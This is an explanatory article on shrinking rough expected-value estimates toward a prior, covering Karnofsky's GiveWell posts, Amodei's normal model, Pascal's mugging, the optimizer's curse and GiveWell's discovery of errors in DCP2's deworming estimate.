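# Discounting expected-value estimates for skeptical priors and model error

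## What is an explicit expected-value estimate, and why might it mislead?

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Economists and philosophers use it to compare choices with uncertain results, and some donors use it to choose between charities. Donors with a fixed budget usually divide the expected value by the cost to get the action's cost-effectiveness, which is the good done per dollar. The usual units are lives saved or disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), which count the years of healthy life lost to illness and early death. GiveWell, a research group that recommends charities, uses these units in *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*.

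A raffle illustrates the other terms. Tickets cost $1 and there is one prize of $100, so if the drum holds 200 tickets, each has an expected value of 50 cents. A regular buyer knows that in past years a ticket was worth about 50 cents, seldom less than 30 or more than 80. Her prior is the probability distribution she assigns to the ticket's value on that basis, before any news of this year's draw. A friend then glances into the drum and guesses that it holds 25 tickets, which would make each worth $4. The difference between the friend's figure and the true value is the estimate error, and its standard deviation measures how far off such guesses tend to be. If the buyer combines the guess with her prior by Bayes's rule, she gets a new distribution, the posterior. Its mean lies between 50 cents and $4, and is close to 50 cents if the friend's guesses tend to be far off.

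An explicit estimate omits that last step. Someone writes down the inputs, many of them guesses, multiplies them, and uses the product without adjusting it.

### Ranking charities by rough products

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued against the practice in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). In the reasoning he criticised, a donor estimates that a dollar spent on some programme does an amount of good V. She admits the figure is extremely rough, but she thinks it is as likely to be too low as too high, so she calls it unbiased and takes V to be the dollar's expected value. She may know little about the charity running the programme, but she reasons that even if it wastes 75% of its money, a quarter of V is still excellent.

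Karnofsky took his examples from the giving advice of the time. In 2010, Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages donations to effective charities, had argued that the charity Deworm the World deserved a recommendation for its treatment programmes alone. According to a standard reference, deworming cost $3.40 per disability-adjusted life year (DALY). About 74% of the charity's spending went to such programmes, so even if the rest achieved nothing, the cost would rise only to $4.60 per DALY. Rough calculations on a website called the Back of the Envelope Guide to Philanthropy implied that lobbying for foreign aid was 8 to 22 times as good an investment as a donation to the health charity VillageReach. Karnofsky had also met many people who thought that charities working against human extinction must come first, because so much was at stake that any imaginable probability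 of success would be enough.

He objected to all of these because the quality of the evidence had no effect on the ranking. Suppose a man can save a drowning child by ruining his $1,000 suit, but at that moment makes a wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If he goes by explicit estimates, he should let the child drown and donate the $1,000 instead. Charities would also benefit from announcing programmes with high theoretical value and publishing nothing about their operations that might lower the estimate.

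Karnofsky thought the purest case was a choice between two restaurants. A new one has 3 reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The new restaurant has the higher average, but hardly anyone would consider it the better bet. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's overall mean, which was then 3.66. Applying that rule to the restaurants, with the beer site's mean, lowers the new one's average to about 3.97 and the older one's to 4.70.

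Unbiased estimates can still mislead. A method is unbiased if its errors cancel out on average across all the cases to which someone applies it, as the errors of three-review averages may well do over many restaurants. But the diner is asking about one restaurant, which she noticed because its score was high, and high scores tend to be too high. (On a scale that stops at five, an average of exactly five cannot be too low.) Smith and Winkler formally described this effect, the optimizer's curse, in 2006, and Coverage Critic's *The optimizer’s curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) explains it in plain language. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect some disappointment, even if no single estimate is biased, and the disappointment tends to be greater when the estimates are rougher.

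### Why work on AI risk invites such estimates

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. Donors cannot look up how often past grants prevented one, so to put a figure on work to reduce the risk from artificial intelligence, they have to combine three estimates: the chance that AI brings about such a catastrophe, how much their money would reduce that chance, and the value of what would otherwise be lost.

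The first of these rests on judgement. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and conceded that such numbers rely heavily on subjective opinion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, defends using them anyway, on the grounds that risk managers often have nothing better than experts' qualitative assessments and that doing nothing is also a choice. There is even less evidence on the second part. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in a passage quoted in the critical blog post *against longtermism*, simply suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted grants would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%.

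The third part makes the products so large. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the best-known argument for its size. He assumed that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up across lives, and that it does not matter when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. He calculated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, there is room for 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Lowering the risk of losing all that by one millionth of one percentage point, a change of 1 in 100 million, is therefore worth 100 million lives in expectation.

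This was Bostrom's conservative figure. If humanity spreads through the accessible universe, he put the lower bound at 10³⁴ years of biological human life. If future minds run mostly on computers, the bound becomes 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² ordinary lifetimes. He then gave this last number only a 1 per cent chance of being correct and considered reducing risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. He wrote that the benefit still equals a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. A reader who reworked the sum in the forum thread *help me understand this expected value calculation* correctly got 10³⁰ from the same inputs. The printed result is too small by a factor of ten billion, but both numbers are so large that the error doesn't change Bostrom's conclusion.

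The claim of astronomical stakes is that the future at risk holds so much value that tiny changes in its probability outweigh ordinary benefits. On Bostrom's account, even the slightest reduction in existential risk could be worth more than saving a billion people for certain. More cautious inputs support a similar conclusion. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism* assumes only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, with ten billion lives in each century, and the expected number of future people is still at least 10¹⁴. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves lists advanced AI among the sources of existential risk and judges that anything that lowered such risks even slightly could plausibly have very high expected value.

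### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, described a troubling argument of a similar form in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if he doesn't get it, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the number is so large that multiplying it by any probability one would naturally write down still gives an expected loss far greater than five dollars. The name alludes to the wager of the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

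*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the case into a dialogue with definite numbers. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet. By Pascal's own estimates, the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one, so he hands it over. Every quantity in the story is finite, so Pascal cannot object that infinite values lead to paradox, as he might with the original wager.

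One natural defence is to believe the mugger less the more he promises. Yudkowsky worried that the probability would not fall fast enough to offset the larger payoff. Standard formal versions of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, give a hypothesis a lower prior probability the longer its shortest description is. But some gigantic numbers have very short descriptions. In the notation Yudkowsky used, two 3s with three arrows between them stand for a tower of exponents more than seven trillion 3s high, and his mugger used four arrows. Adding an arrow lowers the probability a little but increases the payoff enormously. Yudkowsky offered no solution, though he said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay.

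Pascal's mugging is a case in which a barely supported claim of an enormous payoff appears to determine what one should do. It is a problem for anyone who multiplies small probabilities by large payoffs, because the method has no built-in stopping point, so whoever names the biggest number controls the decision. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger makes his case without magic. He asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint in a pub, relying on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act affects it.

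People disagree about whether the case for work on AI risk is a mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the mugging objection is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are very far from tiny. When Karnofsky reposted *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky likewise told him that people who cannot argue for at least a medium probability of a large impact should not bother, and that his own case for the work met this test. This answers only part of the worry, because a donor's estimate also includes how much her donation reduces the probability of catastrophe. That reduction can be tiny even if the catastrophe itself is likely. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumed figures, $10,000 lowers the probability by about one in ten billion.

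### Two corrections

Karnofsky's remedy was Bayesian shrinkage, which treats the explicit estimate as a noisy measurement of the true value and moves it toward the prior mean. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves. An estimate with almost no evidence behind it therefore gets almost no weight, however large it is.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) deals with argument failure, which occurs when the theory, model or calculation behind an estimate is wrong in a way that matters. Because a calculated figure holds only if the argument for it is sound, the paper recommends averaging it with the figure one would expect if the argument were unsound. The weights are the probabilities that the argument is sound and that it is unsound. This can raise an estimate as well as lower it.

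Someone who maximizes expected value can accept both. Toby Ord, a member of Giving What We Can, made this point in a comment on Karnofsky's post on 19 August 2011. He thought the post confused two questions, whether to choose the option with the highest expected value and how to calculate that value. He considered the first not very controversial for decisions of this kind, but thought the use of raw figures in place of correctly calculated expected values deserved criticism. He gave the example of a person who scores 150 on one IQ test. Because the population mean is 100, the best guess for a second test is between 100 and 150, and anyone who predicts another 150 has miscalculated the expected score. He added that Giving What We Can had been making such adjustments informally since before its launch in 2009.

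Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for the post and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought this reading was too narrow. As he understood Karnofsky, expected value may be the right goal but still a bad working method, because explicit calculations are too hard to get right and rules of thumb often do better. He compared using such calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth.

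Karnofsky doubted that Ord agreed with him as much as Ord thought. Giving What We Can still seemed to him to take some cost-effectiveness figures literally, and he opposed the method used in Ord's 2008 paper. Ord replied that he would adjust any estimate using whatever prior suited the quantity. He thought a roughly log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve for quantities that vary by multiples, suited charities in poor countries but not the mugger or the catastrophes in his paper.

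## How does shrinking an estimate toward a prior work?

The beer site's rule depends on knowing how many reviews each beer has. A rough estimate of a charity's value has no such count, so Karnofsky needed a more general way to weigh a single estimate against what a donor already believed. Dario Amodei worked one out for him. In Amodei's model, the prior and the estimate error both follow normal distributions (bell curves), and the result depends on how wide each curve is.

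### The weighted average

Call the true value T. The donor's prior for T is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The estimate m equals T plus an error, and the error has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Under Bayes's rule, the posterior probability of any value of T is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting the estimate m if T were the truth. For two normal curves that product is

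exp[−(T − μ)² / 2σ²] × exp[−(m − T)² / 2s²]

Multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents. The sum is a quadratic in T, so the product is another bell curve, and completing the square gives its centre and its width:

posterior mean = (μ/σ² + m/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²)

posterior variance = 1 / (1/σ² + 1/s²)

The posterior mean is thus an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The estimate's share of the total weight is σ²/(σ² + s²), and the prior mean gets the rest.

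Amodei's write-up for GiveWell illustrates this with men's heights, which he took to have a mean of 69 inches and a standard deviation of 3. Someone measures a man with an instrument whose errors have a standard deviation of 30 inches. The reading gets a weight of 9/(9 + 900), or about 1 per cent. If the reading is 89 inches, the best guess for his height rises from 69 inches to about 69.2.

The beer rule is a special case. The error variance of an average rating is inversely proportional to the number of reviews, so the prior carries the same weight as a fixed number of extra reviews. That number is the variance among reviews of the same beer divided by the variance in true quality among beers. Ten is the right number if the standard deviation of reviews of the same beer is about 3.2 times the standard deviation of true quality among beers.

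Karnofsky's charts in the first post for GiveWell used a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10. In the follow-up post, he let 0 stand for what the donor expects from an average charity and 1 for a charity one standard deviation better, so 0 need not mean that a donation does no good. The table gives the posterior for errors of different sizes.

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
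|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 1.00 |

The arithmetic in the first two rows is correct, but such cases should almost never occur in practice. If the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, estimates will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and an estimate of 10 or more should occur less than once in a trillion tries. A donor who received one should doubt her prior, or the claimed accuracy of the estimate, rather than settle on 5. The last row doesn't have this problem, because estimates with an error standard deviation of 10 will often be that far from zero. Karnofsky's argument is about estimates with large errors like these.

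The same weighting can combine two pieces of evidence. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest and water quality interventions* describes a reanalysis of chlorine dispensers at water sources in Kenya. Direct evidence suggested that the dispensers cut mortality by about 8 per cent, and indirect evidence suggested 3.5 per cent. The direct figure was less certain, so inverse-variance weighting put three quarters of the weight on the indirect one and gave an estimate of 4.6 per cent, compared with 5.75 per cent for a plain average.

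### Why a bigger claim can count for less

To deal with Pascal's mugging, Karnofsky made one more assumption. Someone claims that an action is worth X, in units of the prior's standard deviation, but the claim is so rough that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X. Karnofsky therefore set the standard deviation of the error equal to X. The weight on the claim becomes 1/(1 + X²), and the posterior mean is

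X × 1/(1 + X²) = X/(X² + 1)

For large X, the posterior mean is just under 1/X. It is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. The mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number, because the discount grows faster than the claim.

Karnofsky thought people should react this way. If a stranger demanded $10 and threatened to harm one person, that should carry more weight than a threat to harm a hundred, which should carry more than a threat to harm an unimaginable number. He also used the result against donors who sensed that their estimates were too high and multiplied them by 10 or 20 per cent to be safe. A fixed percentage is the same however rough the estimate is, and a large enough estimate is still enormous after being reduced to a tenth.

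In the follow-up post for GiveWell, Karnofsky plotted the same formula for charities, with the donor's back-of-the-envelope estimate on the horizontal axis and what she should expect after the adjustment on the vertical axis. The curve climbs to 0.5 when the estimate is 1, then sinks back toward zero. A single estimate this rough can therefore never justify her expecting a charity to be more than half a standard deviation better than average, and under her prior about 31 per cent of charities are better than that. As an example, Karnofsky said that if he had calculated that insecticide-treated bed nets cost $0.0001 per life saved, he would have suspected at once that he had made a mistake.

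The curve turns down only because Karnofsky let the error grow with the estimate. If the error stays at 1, the posterior mean is X/2, which rises without limit. With a normal error of any fixed size, a higher estimate always means a higher posterior mean, whatever the prior looks like, because the slope equals the posterior variance divided by the error variance, and variances are never negative.

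Karnofsky set the error's standard deviation equal to the estimate, X, because a rough estimate could always be wrong altogether. If one goes by the estimate alone, the chance that the right figure is zero or less is then 16 per cent, whatever X is. An estimate of 1 has a one-standard-deviation range of 0 to 2, and an estimate of 1,000 has a range of 0 to 2,000. Karnofsky found this reasonable for quick calculations about very different charities, because each calculation uses its own framework and the size of its answer is a clue to how far off it might be.

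Toby Ord agreed that the error should grow but doubted that it should grow so fast. He suggested X/2 or the square root of X instead. With X/2 the curve keeps its shape, but it peaks at 1 instead of 0.5, when the estimate is 2. With the square root of X the posterior mean is X/(1 + X), which climbs toward 1 and never falls. Karnofsky replied that his conclusion held as long as the relationship was linear. It also holds for any error that grows as a power of X higher than the square root, since the curve then eventually falls. But the falling curve depends on a judgement about errors that is hard to test on claims that nobody can check.

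Ron Noble, another commenter, thought the assumption had an absurd consequence. Because a normal error is symmetrical, the better a charity looks, the more seriously the donor must take the possibility that it is the worst ever. Karnofsky answered that this came from using a plain normal curve and would disappear if the donor worked with logarithms of the good done, as Amodei's write-up did. He also admitted that if the error equals the estimate, an estimate near zero must be extremely precise, which is clearly false. He thought this did no harm because the argument concerned high estimates, and said that nobody had yet offered a better model that led to a different conclusion.

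The falling curve has a firmer basis if donors cannot tell careful estimates from careless ones. Suppose half of all estimates have an error of 0.5 and half have an error of 5, and the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An estimate of 1 probably came from a careful analyst, but an estimate of 4 is almost certainly careless, because careful estimates are rarely that high. The posterior mean rises to about 0.85 when the estimate is a little below 2, then drops to about 0.2 when it is 4. After that it rises slowly, because the donor is sure the estimate is careless, and a higher careless estimate is still weak evidence of a higher true value. So a very high estimate can deserve less weight than a moderate one even without a rule that ties error to size.

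Social scientists have described the same pattern in people's careers. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, studied how performance relates to ability when luck and self-reinforcing success make performance unpredictable. As their title suggests, the top performers may then be less able than those just below them.

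### What independent estimates add

One rough estimate can never move the donor far, but she can look for others. Karnofsky supposed that she makes K independent estimates of the same charity, all equally rough, and that each comes out at X. Averaging them still gives X but divides the standard deviation of the error by the square root of K. The posterior mean becomes KX/(K + X²), which peaks at half the square root of K, when X equals the square root of K.

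| Independent estimates that agree | Estimate of 1 | Estimate of 4 | Estimate of 10 | Estimate of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 2.00 | 1.38 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 3.45 | 5.00 | 0.99 |

A charity that scores 10 should rank below one that scores 1 if each score comes from a single estimate, but far above it if each comes from a hundred. To expect a charity to be two standard deviations better than average, the donor needs at least 16 independent estimates that agree on 4. Karnofsky concluded that donors should concentrate on quantifying their options when information is good and on improving the information when it is poor.

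GiveWell was doing something like this before anyone wrote down the formula. It required a charity's estimated cost-effectiveness to exceed a certain level, but paid little attention to how far above that level it was. It then looked for ways the charity's story could be false, and treated each check the story passed as new evidence.

The estimates must be independent, though. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of them is no more informative than two independent ones, and the peak of the curve never rises above about 0.71. Karnofsky expected formal calculations to fall well short of independence because they tend to share data, assumptions and simplifications, so he put more trust in examining a charity from different angles than in repeating the same kind of calculation.

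### The optimizer's curse

So far the donor has been looking at one charity, but in practice she often compares many and then asks about the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated how much disappointment this causes. In their simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate is right on average, with an error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

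The gap widens as the list gets longer. The best-looking of ten worthless options scores about 1.5 on average, and the best-looking of 100 scores about 2.5.

If the options differ in value, the one with the highest estimate is more often the best, and the expected disappointment is smaller. Smith and Winkler (2007) found in their erratum, *Correction to*, that the disappointment shrinks more slowly than they had first reported. With three options spaced one standard deviation of error apart, someone who goes by the estimates picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and her expected disappointment is 0.54, where the original paper had 0.22. At a spacing of two standard deviations, she picks the best one 92 per cent of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.21 instead of 0.05.

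Shrinkage removes the curse if the prior is accurate. Suppose the true values of 100 charities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each is estimated with an error of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.5 on average. Amodei's formula halves it to about 1.8, which is what the chosen charity will deliver on average. The donor doesn't have to deduct anything more for having searched through 100 candidates. If every option is worthless, the accurate prior has no spread, so the formula returns zero whatever the estimates are.

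Coverage Critic points out that Karnofsky's post dealt with this problem without naming it. Similar problems occur in other fields. When builders bid for a contract, for example, the lowest bidder has often underestimated the cost and may lose money on the job. Economists call this the winner's curse.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stressed that the optimizer's mistake is to overvalue her decisions, which need not be bad ones. Suppose an official chooses between two programmes in each of 100 towns, picks the one with the higher estimate, and adds up the winning estimates to forecast the total benefit. If the two programmes are equally good everywhere and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, every choice is as good as the alternative, but the forecast is too high by about 56.

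Researchers who run experiments can try to correct such forecasts from the data alone. One method, cross-fitting, uses part of the data to pick the winning treatment and the rest to estimate its value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that cross-fitting performs best when the treatments are similar, while methods that repeatedly resample the data often have low error when the treatments differ moderately. A donor with one rough calculation per charity has no data to split or resample, so she has to rely on a prior.

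Gelman's reassurance about decisions holds only if the estimates are about equally reliable. Suppose that 50 of the 100 charities have careful estimates, with errors of 0.5, and the other 50 have rough ones, with errors of 5, while true values have the same spread in both groups. The highest rough estimate will average about 11.5 and the highest careful one about 2.5, so a donor who trusts the raw figures will nearly always choose from the rough group. The charity she picks will have a true value of about 0.4, compared with about 2 for the charity with the highest careful estimate.

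Stricter selection can even make the outcome worse. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens modelled performance as skill plus noise and found that the average skill of the survivors may at first rise and later fall.

### When the ranking stays the same

If all the options share the same prior and the same error, shrinkage cannot change their order. The formula multiplies every estimate by the same fraction and adds the same constant, so the highest estimate stays highest. The donor has no reason to choose a different option from the list, but she should expect less from her first choice, which matters if she is comparing it with something outside the list, such as keeping the money for later.

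Shrinking can change the order of estimates when their errors differ. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to 0.1, while an estimate of 1 with an error of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.8. Using different priors can also change the order. If two charities both have an estimate of 4 with an error of 1, but the donor's prior has a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 3 for the second, their posterior means are 2 and 3.6.

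Karnofsky explained in the comments on his GiveWell post why he rated bed nets above deworming, and most of his reasons concerned the size of the error in each estimate. Deaths are easier to count than the effects of a chronic illness. Several randomized trials and large national campaigns had shown similar benefits from nets. For deworming, he knew of only one randomized study that also tried to measure the benefits to untreated people, and it covered 75 schools in one part of Kenya. These reasons support shrinking the deworming estimate more, but he could not say how much more because he had no good way to turn them into a variance.

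Amodei agreed that this was a serious obstacle. He had meant the mathematics to show that explicit estimates mislead, and thought using the formula for an exact correction would be much harder. David Barry, a reader who had tried to do so, replied that formal models are still worth building because they can show where two people disagree and how much it matters. The examples above partly support him. A donor who cannot put a number on either error may still be confident that one is several times larger than the other, which can be enough to determine the ranking.

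### Estimates that already contain a prior

Amodei's formula treats the estimate as raw evidence. Oscar Cunningham objected in a comment that the people who supply such estimates will already have used their own priors, so a reader should adjust an estimate only to the extent that her prior differs from theirs.

Suppose an analyst has evidence that points to 4, with an error of 1, and her prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She shrinks the estimate to 2 and reports that. A donor with the same prior mistakes the 2 for raw evidence and halves it again to get 1, which counts the prior twice. They have the same prior and the same evidence, so they should both end up at 2. If the donor's prior had a mean of 1 instead, the donor would need to ask for the original 4 and apply her own prior, which gives 2.5.

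Eric Neyman, discussing his forum post *How much do you believe your results*, distinguished two meanings of "unbiased". An estimate is unbiased in what he called the frequentist sense if the measurements of charities with a given true value average out to that value. It is unbiased in the Bayesian sense if the true values of charities with a given measurement average out to that measurement. Estimates that are unbiased in the frequentist sense need shrinking, but those that are unbiased in the Bayesian sense are already posterior means, so shrinking them makes them worse.

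The donor in Karnofsky's example could justifiably have used her estimate more or less unchanged if she had considered how rarely any programme does that much good before calling it unbiased. Karnofsky's complaint was that such donors never considered this.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether an estimate has already been adjusted. Ord said that Giving What We Can quoted raw figures in public because it had computed no others, so a donor would be right to shrink them. But if she also marked down the group's recommendations for the same reason, she would be repeating a correction that, by Ord's account, the group had already made informally.

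Many estimates already account for some doubts but not others. An analyst may have allowed for wasteful management but not for the chance that the treatment doesn't work, or may have quietly dropped a line of reasoning because its result looked too good to be true. The reader then has to find out which doubts the estimate already includes and shrink it only for the rest.

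## Where could the prior come from, and how have rough estimates fared when checked?

The formula needs a mean and a standard deviation for the prior, and for most charities nobody has measured either. BeerAdvocate knew the average rating on its site, but it still had to decide how far to move each beer's score toward that average. Karnofsky pointed out in his GiveWell post that the site gave no reason for adding ten imaginary reviews instead of one or a hundred. He believed it had once added more, and recalled that when it cut the number, little-known beers with high scores displaced the mainstream ones that had dominated the list.

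### Averages, spreads and track records

A donor could base a prior on the average of a reference class, a group of projects that resemble the one in question. But a deworming charity belongs to many such classes. Karnofsky mentioned the average deworming charity, the average health charity, the average charity and the average altruistic expenditure of any kind, and added that nobody had the figure for any of them. Broadening the class adds more projects to the average, but they may have less in common with the charity.

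Nick Beckstead, a philosopher and colleague of Ord's at Giving What We Can, thought Karnofsky's prior was fairly reasonable for health charities in poor countries, because people already knew something about how their results vary. He found it implausible as a prior for charity in general, and doubted that it could show that work to prevent human extinction is less cost-effective than health aid. Karnofsky replied, in the comments on his follow-up post for GiveWell, that "the set of all giving opportunities" was an important reference class. He extrapolated to some degree from the sectors he had examined to those he had not. The disagreement is about which grants count as similar, so data on past grants cannot settle it.

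Published cost-effectiveness figures for health programmes at least provide a measured spread. The second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a reference work on which health programmes do the most for the money, contains a large collection. The base-10 logarithms of its figures have a standard deviation of about 0.96, where 1 represents a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. The standard deviation is about 0.73 for the third edition and about 1.15 for a set of figures from NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.96 means that the middle 95 per cent of programmes span nearly four orders of magnitude.

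The true spread is probably narrower, because errors in the published figures add to the variation. If the true values had a standard deviation of 0.8 and the errors had one of 0.5, the published figures would have one of 0.94. Ord also noted that the curve cannot be exactly log-normal. Some health programmes do harm, which a log-normal curve does not allow, and others save so much money that their net cost is close to zero, which makes their cost-effectiveness arbitrarily high.

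A record of how past claims of enormous value turned out would be more direct evidence. Karnofsky had only his own experience, which was that the more GiveWell examined an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. Even a complete record would be hard to interpret, because a few successes can outweigh many failures. If one claim in a thousand is true, and that one is worth ten thousand ordinary projects, a donor who dismisses every claim will be right 999 times out of a thousand, even though the average claim is worth ten ordinary projects. Ord cited smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution, which brought high-yield crops to poor countries, as successes on roughly that scale.

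Karnofsky was also sceptical because he thought there were "mechanisms for philanthropic efficiency", so that if a small donation could do a huge amount of good, someone would probably have made it already. He considered these mechanisms weaker than he would like, but strong enough to make him doubt any sufficiently large claim. The argument works best where many well-informed funders are looking for the same thing, and less well where the people who would benefit cannot pay. Carl Shulman, another commenter, observed that vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. He also cited the search for asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. For a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades, astronomers had found 90 per cent of them and checked whether they would hit the Earth.

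Karnofsky declined to write down a prior. He thought his brain drew on many reference classes at once, and that he would lose accuracy if he considered only what he could name and justify. He denied that this left him with a prior so weak that any estimate could override it, since even the results of one's own past actions give some idea of what to expect. But he admitted that people can use going with their gut as an excuse to believe what they want.

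Karnofsky's readers cited research for and against trusting intuition. Jonah S. cited a study in which people who had to give reasons for their ratings of jam agreed less with professional tasters than people who simply rated it. Tobi Fankhänel cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes's work showing that crude linear formulas often predict better than experts' overall judgement. Karnofsky answered that such a formula is very different from an expected-value calculation, which may be complicated and take guesses as inputs. Both kinds of study need a right answer to compare judgements with, which a donor testing her gut feeling about charities seldom has.

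### David Barry's calculation

On 22 August 2011, four days after Karnofsky's post appeared, David Barry tried to show how much the choice of prior mattered. He started from an estimate of about $100 per life saved, which he attributed to DCP2, for charities that treat schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. He then worked out the cost per life saved of a typical charity in the field, assuming that the $100 estimate was at the edge of the top 5 per cent for cost-effectiveness, that the charities' cost-effectiveness followed a log-normal distribution, and that the middle 95 per cent of them spanned four orders of magnitude.

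On a bell curve, the top 5 per cent starts about 1.65 standard deviations above the middle, and the middle 95 per cent covers about four standard deviations. With a spread of four orders of magnitude across that middle 95 per cent, one standard deviation is one order. The typical charity is therefore 1.65 orders of magnitude worse than the $100 estimate, so it needs 10^(2 + 1.65) dollars, or about $4,500, to save a life. If the middle 95 per cent spans only one order of magnitude, the standard deviation is a quarter of an order and the typical charity needs about $260. The figure is about $670 for two orders and $1,700 for three.

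Barry took GiveWell to assume a spread of four orders of magnitude and Giving What We Can to assume a spread of one, though he spoke for neither. According to Jonah S., GiveWell then expected an international health charity to save a life for under $1,000. Only two of Barry's four figures meet that standard, so the assumed spread alone could decide whether a charity deserved a recommendation. A wider spread makes the donor more pessimistic here because Barry kept the $100 estimate at the edge of the top 5 per cent whatever the spread, so widening the spread moves the typical charity's cost per life further above $100.

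On 26 August, Barry wrote that he had missed one of Karnofsky's key points, that the donor also has to adjust the DCP2 estimate itself. His figures were for the centre of the prior, which would be the donor's final estimate only if she gave the DCP2 estimate no weight. To make the adjustment, she applies the normal model's weighted average to logarithms, which requires a standard deviation for the estimate's error. The table shows the results for standard deviations of half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3), one order (a factor of 10) and two orders (a factor of 100).

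| Range of the middle 95% of charities | Barry's figure | Posterior, error of 0.5 orders | Posterior, error of 1 order | Posterior, error of 2 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | $260 | $210 | $240 | $250 |
| 2 orders | $670 | $260 | $460 | $600 |
| 3 orders | $1,700 | $240 | $620 | $1,200 |
| 4 orders | $4,500 | $210 | $670 | $2,100 |

If the estimate is likely to be off by a factor of 3, the choice of prior hardly matters, because a wider prior has a more pessimistic centre but also gives the estimate more weight, and the two effects nearly cancel. The choice matters a great deal if the estimate could easily be off by a factor of 100.

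All these figures are medians, but a donor who maximizes expected value needs the mean. In Barry's widest field, the median charity spends $4,500 to save a life. If she spread her money evenly across that field, she would save a life for roughly every $320, because the few best charities would do most of the good. Across all four spreads, this average is between about $220 and $390. Another reader, Guy Srinivasan, noticed a similar confusion of mean and median in Amodei's write-up. He redid those calculations using the mean and found that very uncertain measurements still seldom justified a high final estimate.

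### An estimate that was 100 times too good

Within three months of Barry's comment, GiveWell had traced one of DCP2's figures, $3.41 per DALY for treating soil-transmitted worms, back to its spreadsheet. Crouch had relied on this estimate, which made deworming the second most cost-effective programme in DCP2. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* reported five mistakes. Correcting them raised the cost to $326.43, about 96 times as much, and Crouch's $4.60 to about $440.

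Nearly all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from preventing one symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet used the number of children at risk of this impairment as the number who had it, which overstated the cases twentyfold. It also applied a count meant for a million children to a group of about 209,000, which inflated the cases by another factor of five. The official tables of disability weights also had two entries switched. On a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death, they gave the symptom a weight of 0.463, nearly as bad as blindness, instead of 0.024.

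GiveWell became suspicious because these inputs conflicted with other official statistics. They implied that roundworm caused 11.2 million DALYs a year among Latin American schoolchildren through this symptom alone, while the official total for all its symptoms in that group was 31,000. The estimate's authors confirmed the major errors. Their chapter had 18 authors, many of them leading experts on these worms.

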